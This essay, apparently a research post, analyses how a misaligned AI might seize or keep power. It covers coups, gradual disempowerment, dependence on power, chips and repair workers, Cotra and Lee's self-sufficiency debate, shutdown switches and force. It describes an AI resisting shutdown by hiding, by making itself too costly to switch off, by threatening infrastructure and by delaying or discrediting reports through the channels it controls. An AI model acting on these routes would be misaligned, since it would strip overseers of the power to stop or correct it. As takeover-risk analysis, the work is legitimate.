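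None of this makes an AI a hub, but the strike on the Iranian elementary school suggests that people may pass along an AI's mistakes even when they have strong reason to check its output.

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report, is about people who use AI to seize power. A small group normally needs many others to cooperate, and any of them might refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove this obstacle. Granovetter's model shows how much difference a few replacements might make. In one example, 100 officials are deciding whether to refuse an illegal order. Each has a threshold, the number of others who must refuse before they will, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. If people hold all the posts, one refusal leads to another until all 100 refuse. If an AI that never refuses holds ten of the posts, picked at random, the refusals stop at the first missing threshold, and on average only about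 eight people refuse. Real thresholds wouldn't be so evenly spaced, but replacing a few officials could still prevent many more refusals than the number of posts replaced.

A misaligned AI might not need to start a coup itself. One participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone who tried to take over a country with AI would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power. The leader would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it at the same time. He would depend on it as a Roman emperor depended on his guards, and he would have dismissed everyone who might have protected him from it.

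### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slow loss of human influence like the one Hendrycks and colleagues foresee in companies, but extends it to governments and culture. If Sharp is right about where rulers get their power, this would weaken people even if every AI behaved well. A general strike, for example, would do little to a government that got most of its revenue and administration from machines, because it would have little need for the strikers.

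*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume AI progress will continue without interruption. A long pause or a run of expensive failures would give people time to notice what they were losing and take back some of the work.

People could also lose control without any AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Disruption alone could take that ability away. Thousands of AI systems from different companies, each doing a narrow job, might leave nobody able to change how a country worked. This would be a faster version of bureaucracy, which Arendt called "rule by Nobody". It would harm people, but it wouldn't automatically help a misaligned AI, which would have to achieve its goals in the same confusion.

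### Why a hub might not last

Each person in La Boétie's chain stays because they expect to profit, and an AI could offer money or promotion too. But that expectation also depends on everyone else staying. From a credible public report that the AI had its own aims, each official would learn that the AI was dangerous and that all the other officials now knew it. Granovetter describes how a few people leaving a crowd can lead others to leave, which he calls a reverse bandwagon. An AI that had spent years becoming a hub could lose its followers this way within days.

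The AI would benefit if the report had to pass through the hub, because an AI that sorted people's messages and answered their questions could delay the news or cast doubt on it. The Turkish plotters did not control every channel, and an AI probably wouldn't either, as long as people kept other ways to reach one another. Martin similarly said that telephones and short-wave radio help a resistance more than television does, because people can use them to talk to each other.

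Competing AIs would also make deception harder. If the army used one company's models and the finance ministry used another's, each could check what the other's AI was telling people. This would work less well if the models shared flaws or had reason to cooperate. An AI that advised several rivals would also have to keep its stories consistent in case they compared what it had told them.

An adviser also can't give orders. Singh found that coups led by higher-ranking officers succeed more often, and an AI has no rank. It depends on the authority of whoever signs what it writes. A colonel who signs forty routine documents a day without reading them closely would probably still read one that sent tanks into the capital. The AI's influence would be strongest over shortlists, budgets, summaries and similar work that hardly anyone checks. That influence could give it a lot of power over several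 years, and the hidden agents on Cotra's inside route would have this kind of influence over an AI company. But a sudden seizure of power requires people to follow unusual orders, which attract attention.

### Whether people could do without it

How much power an AI could keep after being exposed would depend on why people were using it. Many people stay with a messaging app they dislike because their friends are on it. If a scandal persuades everyone to move in the same week, they no longer have that reason to stay. People can't leave as quickly when nobody else can do the work. If an AI runs a country's pension payments and the staff who understood the old system have retired, everyone could agree to get rid of the AI and still be unable to do so that month.

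It helps to compare how long an institution could manage without the AI with how long it would take to replace it. Suppose a pensions office could make payments by hand for two weeks, but switching to another supplier would take eight. For about six weeks, it would have to either miss payments or use an AI it knew to be hostile. The AI could use that time to bargain or do damage. If the office had kept enough trained staff to make payments by hand for eight weeks, the AI would have little to bargain with. The Ukrainian grid operators were in this better position in 2015 because they could still work the switches by hand.

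Most uses of AI in government probably still resemble the messaging app more than the pensions office. An agency that gets its summaries from one company's model can usually get them from another's, or have a civil servant write them more slowly. That could change without anyone deciding it should, as offices stop hiring people for work that AI does well. Keeping some trained staff and a second supplier would prevent much of this dependence, but it costs money every year and may look wasteful while nothing goes wrong.

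Even an AI that people couldn't replace would be limited in what it could do. If it stopped pension payments, for example, it would harm some of the people who keep its computers running, and they could refuse to continue.

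## What an AI would still need: electricity, chips and force

An AI could last much longer without some of the work people do to keep its computers running than without the rest. A loss of power or cooling would stop it almost at once. Unrepaired faults would shut down more and more of its equipment over months, and within several years it would need new chips. All that time, it would also have to keep people from switching it off.

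### Power and cooling for the next hour

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is about 1.7% of the world total of 28,600 terawatt-hours given in the agency's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026). The agency expects data centres to use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030.

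By 2027 a single rack of AI servers, the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households, and its cooling system would have to remove as much heat as 30 gas boilers produce. If the cooling fails, the servers have to shut down within minutes. Batteries and backup generators can cover a short power cut, but after that the AI depends on power-station staff, grid controllers and the people who deliver the fuel.

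Some American data centre developers are planning gas-fired power plants on site because grid connections take so long. The IEA calculates that, to be reliable, such a plant needs 30 to 70% more capacity than the data centre uses. An AI with its own plant could do without the public grid, but it would still need a gas supplier.

The largest sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes a public database that tracks them with satellite images and building permits. When it opened in 2025, the 13 American sites it covered held about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide, which was equal to roughly 15 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. TechSpot reports that Epoch's researchers can estimate a site's computing power from aerial pictures of its cooling equipment. They estimate that Meta's Prometheus complex in Ohio draws about 691 megawatts.

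Epoch AI warns that data centres under 100 megawatts are harder to find, and one of those could be plenty for an AI trying only to keep running. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second and needs perhaps 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, so a 100-megawatt site could power about 70,000 of them. At a third of their theoretical speed, they could run more than 200,000 of the human-level workers Karnofsky imagined. The concentration of computing power therefore makes it easier to notice somebody training a huge new model than to find copies of an existing one, although the local utility would know the address of any customer using 100 megawatts.

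### Repairs for the next month

The research group AI Impacts estimates that graphics chips, which run most AI, last about 5 to 7 years. If chips of mixed ages last six years on average, a site with 100,000 of them loses about 1,400 a month. The AI could move its work to the remaining chips, so it would lose capacity slowly. A failed transformer or cooling pump is more serious, because it can stop a whole building until somebody brings a replacement. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) reports that data centre developers wait years for some equipment, including transformers.

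Nobody has mapped where the technicians, electricians and telephone engineers who do this work are. They work for thousands of employers, and most of what they maintain also serves homes and hospitals. A government would find it difficult to get all of them to stop helping an AI, and an AI would find it just as difficult to replace them all with people loyal to it.

### New chips for the next few years

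Chip production is far more concentrated. Van de Graaf (2025), writing for the International Monetary Fund, notes that Nvidia designs most of the chips for the most advanced models, and that one company in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all of them. China refines 80 to 90% of the world's silicon, gallium and rare earths, according to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025). The blogger dnhkng writes in *The Silicon Leash* that only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and that it relies on more than 5,000 suppliers. A factory that uses these machines costs $20 to 40 billion and takes three to five years to build.

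The blogger concludes that this supply chain would make even a superintelligent AI depend on human cooperation. That seems right for an AI that wants to grow, but an AI could run on its existing chips for quite a while, so chip supply is the least urgent of its needs, though also the most concentrated. If the chips fail at a constant rate and last six years on average, about 61% would still work after three years and 43% after five. Better software could make up for some of the loss. The IEA says the energy an AI task takes has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Part of that gain came from better hardware, which an AI without chip factories could not get, but it could still shrink its models to fit more copies on the machines it had.

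### Doing without people altogether

An AI that could meet all these needs by itself would be what Cotra calls self-sufficient. She proposed the idea in January 2026 because she thought arguments about whether "artificial general intelligence" had arrived were too vague to settle. Her test is whether AI systems, together with their chips, power plants, factories and robots, could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died.

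The test depends on the machines in place as well as the AI's abilities. An AI that knew how to run a power station would still fail if people ran all the power stations and there were too few robots to replace them. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay automation within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI could do the work. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years, and more likely than not will exist within ten.

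Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. When he and Cotra debated this in Asterisk, much of their disagreement was about why humanoid robots are not yet very useful. Cotra thinks their main problem is poor brains, which AI companies are improving quickly. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades and heal its own cuts.

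Lee also draws on his experience covering robots that worked but spread slowly. Six years before the debate, he saw small delivery robots carry lunches around a university campus and expected them to be everywhere soon. The company behind them has grown a great deal, but its robots are still not everywhere. He can't say exactly why, but he suspects a mixture of repair costs, the need for human help and thin profits.

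Lee and Cotra also disagree about how easily an AI could acquire the knowledge needed to make chips. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a capable AI could work out the rest by reading, experimenting and doing the job badly at first. That is plausible, but the AI would then be learning by physical trial and error, which would expose it to the accidents that a digital plan was supposed to avoid.

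Cotra also mentions a route without humanoid robots, in which superintelligent systems direct laboratory work that produces tiny self-copying machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it might take decades.

### Thousands of helpers or tens of millions

An AI that could direct people might need much less than full self-sufficiency. Cotra asked Lee whether a thousand unskilled workers with cameras and earpieces could keep an AI population going. He thought it would take tens of millions, though such a society might be possible a decade or more before robots could replace everyone.

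Cotra then said she was also imagining millions of robots, with a few thousand people doing the remaining jobs. Lee still thought a few thousand was far too low, because those jobs are scattered around the world. If a robot does 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there for the other 1%. Other people have to climb telephone poles or crawl under floors to connect cables. He wasn't sure whether the number of people needed would be in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

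Cotra guesses that the current AI population needs tens of millions of people. Nobody has counted them, and she would like someone to map the whole chain of production and track how the number changes. The number matters to her because an AI could coerce or win over a few thousand helpers, but tens of millions would be more like a country. They would need food, housing and doctors, so the AI would have to keep a large economy going and would face all the difficulties rulers have in getting people to cooperate.

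### What robots could do in late 2026

Cotra and Lee agree that the number, cost and reliability of humanoid robots are worth watching. IDC, a market research firm, counted nearly 25,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier, according to Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026). For the same six months, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one count of 19,100 worldwide and another of more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report a Chinese industry figure of over 40,000. The counts presumably differ because they use different definitions of a humanoid robot or a shipment.

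According to the Chinese industry report, these robots have moved from small trials into routine use. That may overstate their progress, since *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (Liao, 2026) describes manufacturers putting them to work on trial factory lines. At a conference in Beijing that August, robots sorted smartphones on a conveyor belt, and one demonstrated how it would inspect a power facility. These tasks are useful, but an AI on its own would also need robots that could repair the facility.

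Production could grow quickly enough for Cotra's forecast. If manufacturers make 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and double their output every year, they will have made about 100 million by the end of 2036. How many would still be working then depends on how long they last, which was Lee's main worry. If each robot worked for a year, about 50 million would be in service at the end of 2036. If each worked for only a week and nobody repaired it, about one million would be.

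Waymo's driverless cars are probably the best example of capable machines working in public. Fortune reported in November that Waymo had found its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. That same month, the cars lost access to California's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three of them had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 south of San Francisco, and that another incident involved highway patrol vehicles. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* mentions a widely shared video of a Waymo car trying to pass a police traffic break.

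California's motor vehicle department had already restricted the cars after similar incidents in May, and Waymo had taken steps to correct the problem. The department now called the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety". Its order covered only California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere, while city rides continued. Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026).

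A good average safety record evidently doesn't rule out repeated mistakes in unusual places, and cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistakes. Waymo could at least discover these mistakes by driving in public with a permit, and regulators let it keep most of its service running while it fixed them. A hidden AI's robots would get much less practice in public. They wouldn't have to obey a regulator, but three robots in the wrong place would attract attention, and people would ask who owned them.

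### Whether an AI could test its own survival

An AI would therefore have trouble finding out whether it could manage without people. AI Impacts bases an argument against the idea that an AI might kill everyone without warning on this difficulty. An AI with long-term goals would want to survive, and it would have to try running its whole supply chain to be confident that it could. People would notice an AI making chips or running its own power grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. If it killed everyone without such a test, it would be risking its survival on skills it had never used.

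The AI could instead persuade or force the people with the relevant skills to work for it until it had learned those skills, a possibility that AI Impacts considers. But it would need nearly all of these people, and they live in many countries with different governments. Persuading a small group of its own choosing would be much easier.

A reader objected that the argument never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side, and so overlooks obvious ways to reduce it. There do seem to be several, such as stockpiling spare parts and using the years its existing chips would last to learn. The AI might not have to hide its tests either, since a company that got AI to run a chip factory would boast about it to investors. But companies would test one factory or power station at a time, with people on hand when something went wrong. No company has a business reason to remove everyone from the whole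 supply chain for a year to see whether it keeps running, so the AI would still have to guess how the factories and power stations would work together.

An AI could also take power first and run the tests afterwards. According to The Sociable, a RAND study of how AI might cause human extinction lists four requirements, one of which is the ability to survive and operate without human maintainers. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that there is "no hurry", because an AI that had taken control permanently could spend as long as it liked on the rest of its plan. This is a good answer about chips and robots, but the AI would need electricity throughout and would have to keep control in the meantime.

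### The switch

People can stop an AI today by stopping its programs or cutting its power. OpenAI's *Control Room* (November 2026) describes a system for stopping programs. The system tracks all the jobs in which models produce output on the company's research computers, and it can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The models also stop if the system goes down, so an accident or attack that disabled it should not leave them running.

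Earlier arrangements had been less dependable. In September an automatic shutdown failed, and a training run continued for about two and a half hours after an alert, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

The 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to act. In July, nearly five days passed between the first message that OpenAI's agents left for one another and the moment Hugging Face locked them out. A faster switch would have saved almost none of that time. It also wouldn't help if hidden agents had tampered with the monitoring, as in Cotra's rogue deployment. OpenAI's system covers only its own research computers, so it couldn't stop a copy on somebody else's.

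People may also suspect an AI and still leave it on because stopping it costs too much. Let p be the chance that the AI is dangerous, L the harm that a shutdown would prevent, and C the cost of the shutdown. Stopping it is worthwhile if

p × L > C

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an AI might do a trillion dollars of harm if it isn't shut down. If a shutdown costs a billion dollars, it is justified when people think the harm is at least 0.1% likely. If hospitals, banks and ministries rely on the AI and a shutdown costs 200 billion, people would have to think the harm at least 20% likely. An AI could therefore protect itself by being useful, without guarding anything. The cost of a shutdown will probably rise as more organisations come to depend on AI, while the evidence of danger may not get any clearer.

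So far companies have accepted some delay and expense for the sake of caution. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026, and its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic said at the time that it did not need to slow down. A company that stops alone bears the whole cost and may lose customers to a rival, while everyone shares the benefit. A law could change this, and American lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill that month, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office.

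### Force

If the people in charge did decide to stop an AI, it would need force, or the threat of it, to resist. The police who now protect data centres would enforce a shutdown if a government ordered one. A handful of governments could reach most of the largest sites, since most of those that Epoch AI tracks are in the United States. The simplest method would be to disconnect the power line. Data centres use less than 2% of the world's electricity, so grid operators could cut them off and still supply nearly everyone else. Governments at war could also attack data centres, and the IEA notes that those in conflict zones have already become targets.

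A large data centre is hard to defend. It can't move, and it may need millions of gallons of cooling water a day, according to the IMF. Its defenders also have to guard the water supply, the power line and the fibre-optic cables, which may run for many miles. The same would be true of Karnofsky's AI headquarters. An AI could spread itself among many small sites instead, which would make it harder to destroy. But it couldn't hold any of them against a determined police force, and it would lose the big clusters it might want to train better models.

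Until there are large numbers of reliable armed robots, defence would also require soldiers who obey. An AI with no army might instead make threats, for example to damage the power grid or release a weapon if anyone attacked it. The threat would have to be credible, and the AI would have to reveal itself to make it.

### What has to come before a takeover

The order in which an AI would need these things depends on what it meant to do with people.

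| Need | If people go on working | If the AI means to do without people |
|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling | Utilities go on supplying both | Robots must run both beforehand |
| Repairs | Technicians go on making them | Robots must make most of them beforehand, with spare parts in stock |
| New chips | Chip makers go on selling them | Can wait a few years |
| Protection against shutdown | Needed beforehand | Needed until people can no longer act |

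In 2026 an AI would have nowhere near enough robots to do without people, and Cotra agrees that no AI is self-sufficient yet. But she thinks an AI could plausibly take over the world and keep firm control while people still did key physical work. In that case, the only physical need it would have to meet before taking over is protection against shutdown. It could avoid shutdown for a time by staying hidden, or because shutting it down would do more harm than people were willing to accept.

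People might well keep working for such an AI even after they knew about it. Ukrainian engineers continued to operate the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant after Russian troops seized it in March 2022, partly because abandoning it would be dangerous. An AI might not have soldiers on site as Russia did, but most people who maintain a power grid have a similar reason to stay, since their families use the electricity too. However, they could still disconnect a data centre without cutting off the town, so the AI would have to watch them, frighten them or keep them content until it had robots to replace them.
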